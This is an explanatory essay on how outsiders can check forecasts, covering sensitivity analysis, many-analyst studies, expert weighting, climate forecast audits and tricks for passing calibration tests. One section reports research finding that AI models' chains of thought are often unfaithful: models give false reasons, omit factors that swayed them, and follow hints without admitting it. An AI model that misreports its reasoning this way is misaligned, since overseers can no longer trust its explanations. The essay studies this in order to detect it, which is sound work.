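- The mean forecast is 2%. The four cells differ from it by −1, −1, 0 and 2 points, so the variance is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5.
- If the clearing had no effect, the average forecast is 1%. If it sped up the runoff, the average is 3%. The variance of these two averages is 1, so the index for the clearing is 1/1.5 = 0.67.
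- If the operator lowers the reservoir, the average is 1.5%. If not, it is 2.5%. The variance of these averages is 0.25, so the index for the reservoir is 0.25/1.5 = 0.17.

The two indices add up to 0.83, and the remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction. A "total" index also includes each assumption's interactions. For the reservoir it is 0.33, compared with 0.17 without the interaction and zero in the one-at-a-time analysis.

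When the assumptions are independent of each other, the first-order index is also the share of the variance that the council can expect to remove by finding out the truth about that assumption. Learning whether the clearing sped up the runoff would remove two-thirds of the variance on average, so the council should hire the soil scientist before it questions the reservoir's operator.

A Sobol index combines an input's effect on the forecast with the uncertainty about the inputs, so any error in the estimated uncertainty carries over to the index. If the council gave the faster runoff a 10% probability instead of 50%, the reservoir's first-order index would fall from 0.17 to about 0.02, even though nothing about the river had changed.

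### A model with 940 inputs

Twenty yes-or-no assumptions have more than a million combinations, so modellers usually have to run the model on a sample of them. One model tested this way is CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London that the British government partly relied on when it chose its response to COVID-19 in March 2020. CovidSim creates a network of individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and estimates how measures such as closing schools would affect the spread of the disease.

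In 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis of how an epidemic model's forecasts of deaths depended on its inputs. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccines, played no part in the COVID-19 forecasts. They tried 60 parameters in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the main analysis. They gave each of the 19 a range of possible values and ran the model about 3,000 times in each of two scenarios. The scenarios differed in how contagious the virus was and in how many intensive care cases it took to trigger or lift restrictions.

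Three parameters alone accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the assumed effect of social distancing on contacts. The separate effects of all 19 parameters (their first-order indices) added up to a little under 80% of the variance in the first scenario and about 90% in the second, and interactions between parameters explained the rest. An outsider could therefore have done most of the useful checking on these three of the 940 inputs.

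The results also show how much uncertainty a single figure can leave out. In the first scenario, Imperial's published figure was 8,700 deaths. Varying the inputs gave an average almost twice as high, and some unlikely combinations gave five or six times the published figure. In relative terms, the output was about three times as uncertain as the inputs in this scenario, and about twice as uncertain in the other.

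Yet neither scenario's range of forecasts matched the deaths that Britain then recorded. Simulated infections rose too slowly at the start, which suggests that the epidemic began earlier than the model assumed. Varying the 19 parameters couldn't correct for a wrong scenario or for a process missing from the model. But the Imperial team had not claimed that its figures would match events in the following months. It mainly argued that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

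An evaluator should ask modellers to vary the structure of a model as well as its parameters. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) does this for a simulated COVID-19 outbreak. When immunity wore off after 180 days instead of being permanent, the peak infection rate rose by 22.3% and deaths rose by 15,240. When most cases were severe instead of mild, the peak rose by 8.1% and deaths rose by 31,100. The immunity assumption had the larger effect on the peak but the smaller effect on deaths, so the evaluator has to decide which output matters before ranking the assumptions.

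### Choices that nobody writes down

Sensitivity analysis can only vary assumptions that someone has identified. To find out how much unidentified assumptions matter, researchers have given many analysts the same data and the same question. In the first such study, by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), analysts tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players. They produced 29 different statistical models, with results ranging from modestly negative to strongly positive.

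Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger study and tried to explain the differences. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and healthcare. Every team received the same survey data from 31 countries, along with figures on immigration. The teams first reproduced part of an earlier study to become familiar with the data, then designed their own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so they had no incentive to produce a striking result.

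Seventy-one teams submitted numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16.9% were positive and significant, and slightly more than half were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

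Breznau and colleagues then recorded 166 features of the models and the teams, including the choice of survey question, the statistical method and the researchers' own views on immigration. They tried to predict the results from the 107 features that at least three teams shared. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior belief was significantly associated with a team's results.

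Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data had two main measures of immigration and six of support for policies, on subjects from jobs to housing. If immigration reduces support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, correct analyses of the two will disagree. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell is right that some of the disagreement may come from testing different hypotheses, but probably not most of it, since the survey question and the immigration measure were among the recorded choices, which explained very little of the disagreement.

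The same thing happens outside the social sciences. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on a single set of brain images. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and their conclusions varied.

These studies concern analyses of existing data, but many forecasts begin with such an analysis. Breznau and colleagues think that many of the choices are so small that researchers don't notice making them. If so, an engineer can answer every question honestly and still leave out choices that changed the result. The council could instead give the flood record to a second engineer who hasn't seen the first one's work. If their numbers differ, the two can compare their calculations step by step to find out why, and will probably discover assumptions that neither would have listed.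 If the numbers agree, the council learns less, because both engineers may have been taught the same habits.

### Who framed the forecast, and why

All of these checks take the forecaster's question as given. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and his colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) defines it as an extension of sensitivity analysis to the whole modelling process, including motivation, power relations, hidden assumptions and normative frameworks. One of its rules is that modellers should find the sensitive assumptions "before these find you", that is, before critics do. The paper also suggests that journals and regulators could ask modellers to submit an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis with their results and, where relevant, to discuss the model's purpose, its funding and what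 it leaves out.

An earlier paper, *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), explains why this matters in policy disputes. One side may want a forecast to seem more certain than it is, while another may exaggerate the doubts to delay a decision. As a remedy, the paper proposes an "extended peer community", in which the people affected by a model can examine it using their own knowledge.

In the river town, the engineer's calculation may be sound even though the question is biased towards one answer. If the council asked only for the chance that water reaches the houses, the report won't include the possibility that moving twelve houses uphill would cost less than a levee. If a developer who wants to build on the flood plain paid for the report, the engineer may have been told to assume no further building upstream. A farmer who has watched that field flood for forty years may also know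 something neither engineer does.

Knowing about motives is most useful for deciding which assumptions to vary. When a client chose an assumption and stands to gain from it, the council should ask what the forecast would be without it.

### Are an AI system's stated premises the ones it used?

An AI system will usually give reasons for a forecast, and the council can audit these as it would a consultant's. But the system may not have used those reasons to reach its number. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

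Many current language models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that these chains are often unfaithful, citing experiments from 2023 in which models gave false reasons for their answers. The paper also explains why chains of thought seem promising. People often reveal something about how they reason when they think aloud, and a chain of thought is already in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to decode it.

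Researchers can't yet read a model's internal reasoning directly, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several signs that a model's stated reasoning may not be what led to its answer. The model may use different arguments to justify the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, change its answer because of a hint in the prompt and then argue for the new one, or give steps that contradict its conclusion. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how other researchers intervene directly by cutting a chain of thought short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake in its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

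Models trained to reason at length do better on such tests, though not perfectly. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested three of them, and *Lie to Me* describes the result as a substantial improvement over models without such training. *Lie to Me* notes that the test used only one set of multiple-choice questions and one kind of hint, which plays on a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful but "still not entirely faithful". These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

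*Lie to Me* also reports that a model's private draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines too. A council that sees only the final explanation may therefore be reading the less reliable version. *Lie to Me* also finds that a model can appear faithful while omitting a key factor from its reasoning, so an evaluator can't rely on an explanation just because everything in it is true.

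Most of this research used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how often the reasons an AI system gives for a forecast are the real ones. But the council can use the same method. Suppose a system puts the chance of a flood at 3% a year and gives the cleared forest as the main reason. In a new conversation, the council can give it the same information except that the forest is still standing. If the forecast is still 3%, the clearing probably had little effect on it. The council could also add that the mayor wants a levee. If the forecast rises and the explanation doesn't mention the mayor, the explanation has left out something that affected the forecast. The council should repeat each version several times, because these systems can give different answers to the same question.

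If a soil scientist confirms the stated premises and the council can repeat the calculation that leads from them to 3%, the argument is good even if it isn't how the system arrived at the figure. The explanation's faithfulness matters much more when there is no such calculation. For example, a system may list five considerations and then give a forecast of "about 3%", when nothing in the list makes 3% more reasonable than 1% or 6%. The council would then be relying on a process it can't see, and the list might make it falsely confident that it had checked the forecast.

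### What an outsider's list leaves out

A hydrologist might object to the whole procedure because the council's list will omit assumptions that only hydrologists know, and a good deal of evidence supports this objection. Dewar and colleagues found implicit assumptions the hardest to identify, and say that finding them usually requires detailed knowledge of the plan. They also accept that no one can know when a list is complete. The scientists who analysed CovidSim were experts in simulation but still needed advice from Imperial's own team to choose which of the 940 parameters to vary.

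Dewar warns that an organisation may forget the assumptions behind a successful plan, or treat them as beyond challenge because everyone there accepts them. He recommends giving outsiders the list of assumptions with a note saying that these are all the planners could think of. This encourages them to add something that seems obvious but isn't on the list, and Dewar says some of the most critical implicit assumptions were found this way. The council could therefore ask the engineer for a first list, show it to the consultant, who sees the river differently, and then add to it.

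It can also estimate roughly how many assumptions are still missing, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the engineer and the consultant work separately, and the engineer lists 12 assumptions and the consultant 10, with 6 on both lists. The engineer has found 6 of the consultant's 10, or 60%. If he found the same share of all the assumptions, his 12 are 60% of the total, so the total is 20. Together the two have listed 16, so about four are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because both will tend to notice the obvious assumptions and miss the subtle ones. In particular, the method can't count an assumption that everyone in their field shares and nobody notices.

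An audit is therefore better at showing that a forecast is bad than that it is good. One false premise can be enough to reject the engineer's 1%, but confirming every listed premise doesn't rule out a false one that nobody listed. If the audit gives a range of 1% to 4% a year, the council should also ask whether it would make the same decision if the figure were somewhat outside that range.

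## What does a record of past predictions show?

An audit can miss a false premise that nobody thought to list, but the premise's effects may still show up in the forecaster's record. If the town's engineer is wrong about how the river behaves, his forecasts should do worse over time than those of someone who is right, even if nobody can say why. Few forecasters keep a complete record, though, so the council may have to set up its own test.

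### Setting up the test

Suppose the consultant claims that her forecasts of high water are more accurate than forecasts based on historical frequency. The council could choose river gauges across the region and ask her every autumn for the probability that each river will pass a stated height by the end of March.

The council should write down the questions, the deadline and the scoring rule before it sees any forecasts. Each question needs a named gauge and an exact height, because a question like "Will there be serious flooding this winter?" lets both sides claim success afterwards. It should also decide in advance what happens if a gauge breaks.

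The score has to include every forecast, because a forecaster who can withdraw bad forecasts or skip hard questions will look better than she is. If the consultant skips a question, the council can enter the historical frequency as her answer, so that skipping doesn't improve her score relative to the baseline.

The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even a Brier score as low as 0.05 may show no skill, because if the rivers pass their marks only 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% will do slightly better, scoring 0.0475. Good calibration isn't enough for the council to pass a forecaster either, since a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve it.

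Keeping the questions close to the claim at issue is harder. The levee decision depends on a rare flood over thirty years, while the test covers ordinary high water over one winter. The council could set the heights in its questions as near to flood level as it can while still expecting some rivers to reach them. Even then, it has to assume that someone who is good at predicting high water over one winter is also good at predicting rare floods over thirty years.

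Past winters give faster results, as long as the consultant didn't use them to build her method. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, suggest withholding a block of years and asking for forecasts one year ahead, then two, and so on up to about twenty. They add that the tester can disguise the years, so that nobody recognises a famous one. (This may not be enough for an AI system, which may have read about those winters in training.)

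### How many questions?

Suppose the baseline's average Brier score is 0.20 and the consultant's true long-run average is 0.16. On each question, the council subtracts her score from the baseline's. The differences average 0.04 in her favour, but they vary a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. The average over n questions then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.2/√n.

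The council wants at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, in either direction, so the observed average must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting her advantage if it is real, which requires another 0.84. The true difference of 0.04 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

n = (2.80 × 0.2 / 0.04)² = 14² = 196 questions.

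With only 50 questions, the council would have about a 29% chance of detecting her advantage. If the advantage were 0.02 instead of 0.04, the council would need 784 questions.

These figures apply only if the questions are independent. If one storm decides the outcome at four gauges, the council learns less from those four questions than from four questions about separate storms. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between the score differences within a group. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5 and the council needs 490 questions.

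Many experts will never answer that many scoreable questions in a career. If the consultant fails to beat the baseline on 50 questions, that is only weak evidence against her.

### Political experts and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected enough forecasts to overcome this problem. For a study published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. The project ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and participants divided ten points among them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives a total of about 29,000 predictions, whereas Green and Armstrong give over 82,000. The larger figure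 may count each probability separately, since about 27,000 answers with three probabilities each would make 82,000.

Tetlock scored the participants on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Green and Armstrong summarise the results as showing that the experts barely outperformed non-experts, if at all, and that neither group did well against simple rules. They conclude that expert forecasts have no value in complex and uncertain situations unless the experts follow tested forecasting methods.

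That conclusion goes further than Tetlock's study does. He asked people about subjects inside and outside their specialities, so many of the "non-experts" were professionals answering questions outside their own field. His results suggest that specialising added little to what a well-informed professional already knew. They don't show that knowledge is useless, or that experts in other fields do as badly. Green and Armstrong themselves make an exception for weather forecasts up to five days ahead, because those forecasters quickly find out whether and why they were wrong.

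Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for five teams and a control group. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

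In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock credited the project's performance to recruiting the right people, letting them work together, training them, and using an "extremizing" algorithm, which moved the forecasters' combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The project put the best 2% of its first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces, and knew they were independent, should say 93%. Extremizing the average moves it toward 93%. If all three had found the same evidence, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

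This makes it harder to say whose record it is. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a later review of the evidence, first credited a result to superforecasters and then, after discussion, to the project's "best-performing aggregation method". A council that hires one superforecaster doesn't get the team or the algorithm. The review also mentions a later tournament in which a team of designated top forecasters did much worse than another team, although one of the reviewers was on the winning team.

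The tournament's questions also limit what the council can learn from the results. Most had deadlines a month to a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%. A question about a flood with a 2% yearly chance would fall below that range if it covered one year, and its deadline would be far too distant if it covered thirty.

### Weighting experts by their answers

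Experts sometimes disagree about a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as how high a river will rise in the worst storm of the next thirty years. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for such cases. It gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

The council first needs seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the council knows or will soon know. It might ask about last winter's peak heights at 20 gauges, before anyone publishes them. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each height. An expert who answers 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2 metres thinks there is a 5% chance the true height is below 1.0, a 50% chance it is below 1.4, and a 95% chance it is below 2.2.

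These three numbers create four ranges. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one true value in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. To calculate it, Cooke uses the statistic

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

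where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in range i, and pᵢ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The statistic is zero for a perfect match. A standard table, for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, converts it into a probability.

An expert could stay calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range, using Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of that range in each of the expert's four parts. If plausible heights run from 0 to 100 centimetres, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04.

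As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the two scores combine into an overall score that determines each expert's weight. In the usual version the model multiplies them, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
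|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 44% |
| Consultant | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 56% |
| Hydrologist | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | about 0% |

The consultant gets the most weight because her ranges are narrower than the engineer's, although she is slightly overconfident. The hydrologist's ranges are narrower still, but half the true values fell outside them when only a tenth should have. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because information scores differ by small factors and calibration scores by factors of thousands. The calibration score also depends on the number of seed questions. If the consultant had the same proportions over 200 questions, her calibration score would be 0.0005, so the council should compare only experts who answered the same set.

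Finally, the council uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the question it cares about. It shouldn't average their percentiles instead. If one expert is sure the river will rise one metre and another is sure it will rise two, averaging the percentiles gives a confident forecast of 1.5 metres, which both of them think is wrong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that averaging percentiles increases prediction error, and that it does more harm with equal weights than with performance weights.

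### Does the weighting beat a plain average?

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning their answers to the seed questions were compatible with good calibration. This is a strong reason to test experts before relying on their stated ranges.

It is less clear whether the weights improve on a simple average. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions in all but one of the 33 studies, but those questions had also determined the weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether the advantage would hold on questions that hadn't been used to set them.

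A fair test is difficult because nobody can yet measure what the experts are really being asked about. Researchers have instead split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts. The weights are mostly noise if few questions are used to set them, and the test can't distinguish the two averages if few are left for testing. The alternative of leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. If an expert badly misses question 7, leaving it out raises his calibration score, so he gets extra weight on the question he got wrong.

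*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie, used some questions to weight the experts and held out the rest. The performance-weighted combination did somewhat worse on the held-out questions than on those that set the weights, but still did better than equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues also report that the median of the performance-weighted combination improved on a baseline by 58%, compared with 29% for the median of the equally weighted combination.

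Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his co-workers, and the advantage would be more credible if critics had found it too. The council can still use the seed questions to identify someone like the invented hydrologist, whose ranges nobody should take at face value. But it will need a specialist's help to choose the questions, because an outsider can't easily tell whether skill at predicting last winter's peaks is relevant to predicting extreme storms.

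### An audit of climate forecasts

The best-documented attempt to judge a field's forecasts without its domain knowledge began with Green and Armstrong's 2007 audit of climate projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They specialized in forecasting, not climate. Armstrong, a professor of marketing, had led a project that turned research from economics, medicine, psychology and other fields into 140 forecasting principles, such as "Keep forecasting methods simple". Forty experts formulated the principles and 123 reviewed them, though Green and Armstrong judged that only 31 had strong empirical support.

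They chose the IPCC's report because most climate experts who answered their survey considered it the most credible source. Each read the chapter on evaluating climate models, then independently spent about an hour rating it from −2 to +2 on each principle. They judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant and found enough information to rate 89. In their view, the chapter violated 72 of those 89 principles, including 60 clear violations. They concluded that predictions of warming had "no more credence" than predictions of cooling, and recommended a forecast of no change until someone showed that another method did better.

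The two raters' average ratings, −1.37 and −1.35, were almost identical. But both had helped develop the audit software, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratings were right. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published.

Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008), in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, applied the same method to two of the nine US government reports behind a proposal to list polar bears as a threatened species. They considered 116 principles relevant to the better-known report and found that it properly applied 17, clearly violated 41 and apparently violated 32. They lacked the information to judge the other 26.

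Some of the auditors' points required little knowledge of bears. The report's summary predicted the loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century, while one of its models gave an average decline of 17%. The auditors believed that the larger figure came from a second model, which relied on the judgement of a single expert. Any careful reader could have asked the scientists to explain the difference. Other ratings were more doubtful. The auditors said that all nine reports broke the principle of independence from politics, and cited as evidence a heading that described the reports as a strategy "to Support" the listing decision.

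### What the climate scientists replied

Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009), several of whom had written the audited reports, replied in *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* that every claim in the audit was mistaken or misleading. They argued that the alleged violations were incorrect or based on misconceptions about the Arctic, polar bear biology or mathematical methods, and that the principles were too ambiguous and subjective for auditing scientific work. WHOI's *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009), a press release from the oceanographic institution where Caswell worked, points out that the three auditors were a physicist and two economists.

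A reply to the earlier audit shows more precisely how missing domain knowledge can spoil a rating. Green and Armstrong had decided that the IPCC clearly violated the principle that forecasters should measure errors on data they didn't use to build the model. In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (cited as Gavin, 2007) objected that they had misunderstood which data the modellers used. He wrote that modellers mostly adjusted their models to the present-day climate and didn't use the history of temperature changes to make projections. He added that they had then tested the models on ice-age conditions and on the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, having forecast that cooling before it happened.

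The principle was sound, and an outsider could reasonably ask whether the modellers had followed it, but the auditor had to know how people build climate models to answer. Green and Armstrong's rating of −2 was wrong, although they had some reason to be suspicious, since climate researchers later acknowledged that modellers don't always keep their adjustments separate from simulations of the past.

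### Comparing old projections with the temperatures that followed

The projections also made claims about temperature that people could check, and the auditors tried this first. In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) reported that the projections' errors were more than seven times as large as those of a no-change forecast. They had applied the IPCC's 1992 projection of about 0.03 °C of warming a year to the years 1851 to 1975. But the IPCC had projected that rate for a future in which greenhouse gases increased quickly, and they increased much more slowly in those years, so the errors don't show that the projection was wrong.

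Forecasting researchers who looked in more detail also found weaknesses. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) compared statistical extrapolations with a leading British climate model, and the extrapolations performed strongly. *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* says that all six of their extrapolation methods beat the model's "business as usual" projections over the 20 years to 2007. This is a fair challenge to the model's ability to forecast over twenty years. However, these projections include a guess about emissions, so their error doesn't show whether the physics or the guess was wrong.

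In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures recorded after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this criterion.

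They then allowed for errors in the assumed emissions. Climate scientists call an outside influence on the planet's energy balance a "forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases are the main example. Hausfather and colleagues divided the projected warming by the projected increase in forcing and compared this ratio with the observed one. They multiplied each ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express it in degrees. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

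James Hansen's 1988 projection of global warming shows why it helps to check a forecast's assumptions separately from its model. The scenario he considered most plausible predicted about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing (the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming) also grew 27% faster in that scenario than it actually did, largely because Hansen overestimated future methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's warming per unit of forcing was only about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. An evaluator who looked only at temperature would have blamed the model's physics for an error that came mostly from overestimating emissions.

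The same method can also show that an accurate prediction deserves less credit. Several models from the 1970s predicted temperature well because two errors cancelled. The models left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their temperatures respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the total heating effect too weak. Their success gives little reason to trust them in a period when the two errors no longer offset each other.

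Hausfather and colleagues also compared each projection with a forecast of no change, the baseline that the auditors had recommended. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 for a projection that does worse than this baseline. The average score was 0.69, so a typical projection's error was about 31% of the baseline's. The lowest score for temperature was 0.19, which means all 17 projections beat the no-change forecast that Green and Armstrong had preferred.

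The projections cover overlapping years on the same planet, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent successes would be. Schmidt is one of the paper's four authors, so the comparison doesn't come from a neutral party, although the team published its data and code. The 1970s projections are still impressive evidence, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, and extending that trend would have given a wrong forecast. The comparison covers only global temperature, so it doesn't test the forecasts for polar bears.

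### What the audits got wrong

Green and Armstrong treated the number of violations as evidence about the forecast, but they had no data linking violations to accuracy. They reported that nobody had published a forecasting audit of this kind before, so nobody knew how often accurate forecasts fail such an audit.

They also drew a strong conclusion from the absence of proof. Even if they had been right that the IPCC hadn't shown that its methods beat a no-change forecast, it wouldn't follow that warming was no more likely than cooling, because the physical reasons to expect greenhouse gases to warm the planet don't depend on whether a chapter follows a checklist.

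Yet they were right to demand a comparison with a simple baseline on later data, even though the result eventually counted against them. An outsider can use a checklist to find the questions that a specialist should answer. When the specialist replies that a rule doesn't apply, the outsider should ask for an example that somebody else can verify, such as the forecast made before the effects of Pinatubo were known.

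### When a good record stops being evidence

A record shows how well a forecaster did under particular conditions. If the engineer forecast the river well for twenty winters before the power company built its reservoir, his record shows only how well he forecast the river without a dam. The council can check whether those winters included any comparable change, and whether he did well in both wet and dry periods. A method that stayed accurate through one change is more likely to stay accurate through another, though it may still fail if the next change is of a different kind.

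The council's own decision can cause the change. Suppose 50 houses stand on the flood plain and the yearly chance of a flood is 2%, so on average one house floods each year. A levee that cuts the chance to 0.5% should reduce this to one house every four years. But the levee makes the land seem safe, and developers build until there are 300 houses behind it. The average is then 1.5 houses a year, more than before the levee. A forecaster who had correctly predicted flood damage for decades could miss this increase if her model kept the number of houses fixed.

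The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic models in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. The models relied on past relationships, such as the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. But those relationships depended on habits people had formed under the policies of the time. If a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so the old relationship weakens. A model's forecasting record under one policy is therefore poor evidence of how well it will predict the effects of a new one, unless the model also represents how people will respond.

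A perfect record can also come from selection. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Ten are skilled and right 80% of the time, while the other 990 guess. On average, about 1.07 of the skilled people and 0.97 of the guessers will get all ten right, so someone with a perfect record has only about a 53% chance of being skilled. A council that meets this person and never hears about the other 999 might be far more impressed, because a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record. The same thing happens when one analyst tries 1,000 models on the old flood data and shows the council only the best.

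The council should therefore ask how many forecasters or models there were at the start, and then score the chosen one on new questions. On ten more predictions, a skilled forecaster would average eight correct and a guesser five. The Good Judgment Project similarly chose its elite forecasters by their first-year results and scored them in later years.

Selection is hardest to detect when the event is rare. Suppose a hundred independent questions each concern a disaster with a 1% chance. A reckless forecaster says 0% every time, and a careful one says 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. The reckless forecaster would then have a perfect Brier score of 0, and the careful one would have 0.0001. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens, but it would reveal the reckless forecaster's error only after the first disaster. The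 council could score both people on smaller floods, which come every few years. But melting snow may cause most of those floods, while only a rare kind of storm can overtop a levee. A forecaster may understand one cause but not the other.

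## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

The council has so far assumed that forecasters report what they believe. But someone who knows nothing about rivers could study the council's test and choose forecasts only to pass it. Economists call this person a strategic forecaster, and since the late 1990s they have worked out which tests a strategic forecaster can pass and under what assumptions the council can prevent it.

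### Calibration without knowledge

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a very easy test. Alice compares the average of Bob's daily rain forecasts with the share of rainy days. Bob knows nothing about the weather, but he keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days. He says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% when the total is below zero and 0% when it is above zero. The total never gets further than half a day from zero, so after 100 days Bob's average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, although his forecasts are useless.

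Calibration is a harder test, because Alice looks separately at the days on which Bob gave each probability. If Bob follows a fixed rule, some sequence of weather will make him fail, such as one in which it rains exactly when he gives rain less than a 50% chance. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that Bob can avoid this by choosing his forecasts partly at random. He will then almost certainly be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather, as long as each day's weather doesn't depend on that day's random choice.

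A simple version of the method appears in lecture slides by the economist Luciano Pomatto (Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*). Bob says only 25% or 75%. Alice considers him calibrated if it rains on at most half of his 25% days and at least half of his 75% days. Bob keeps two error counts:

- Count A rises by half a point when he says 25% and it rains, and falls by half a point when he says 25% and it stays dry.
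- Count B rises by half a point when he says 75% and it stays dry, and falls by half a point when he says 75% and it rains.

If A is zero or less, he says 25%. If B is zero or less, he says 75%. If both are positive, he says 25% with probability B/(A + B) and 75% otherwise, so he usually avoids the forecast that has done worse.

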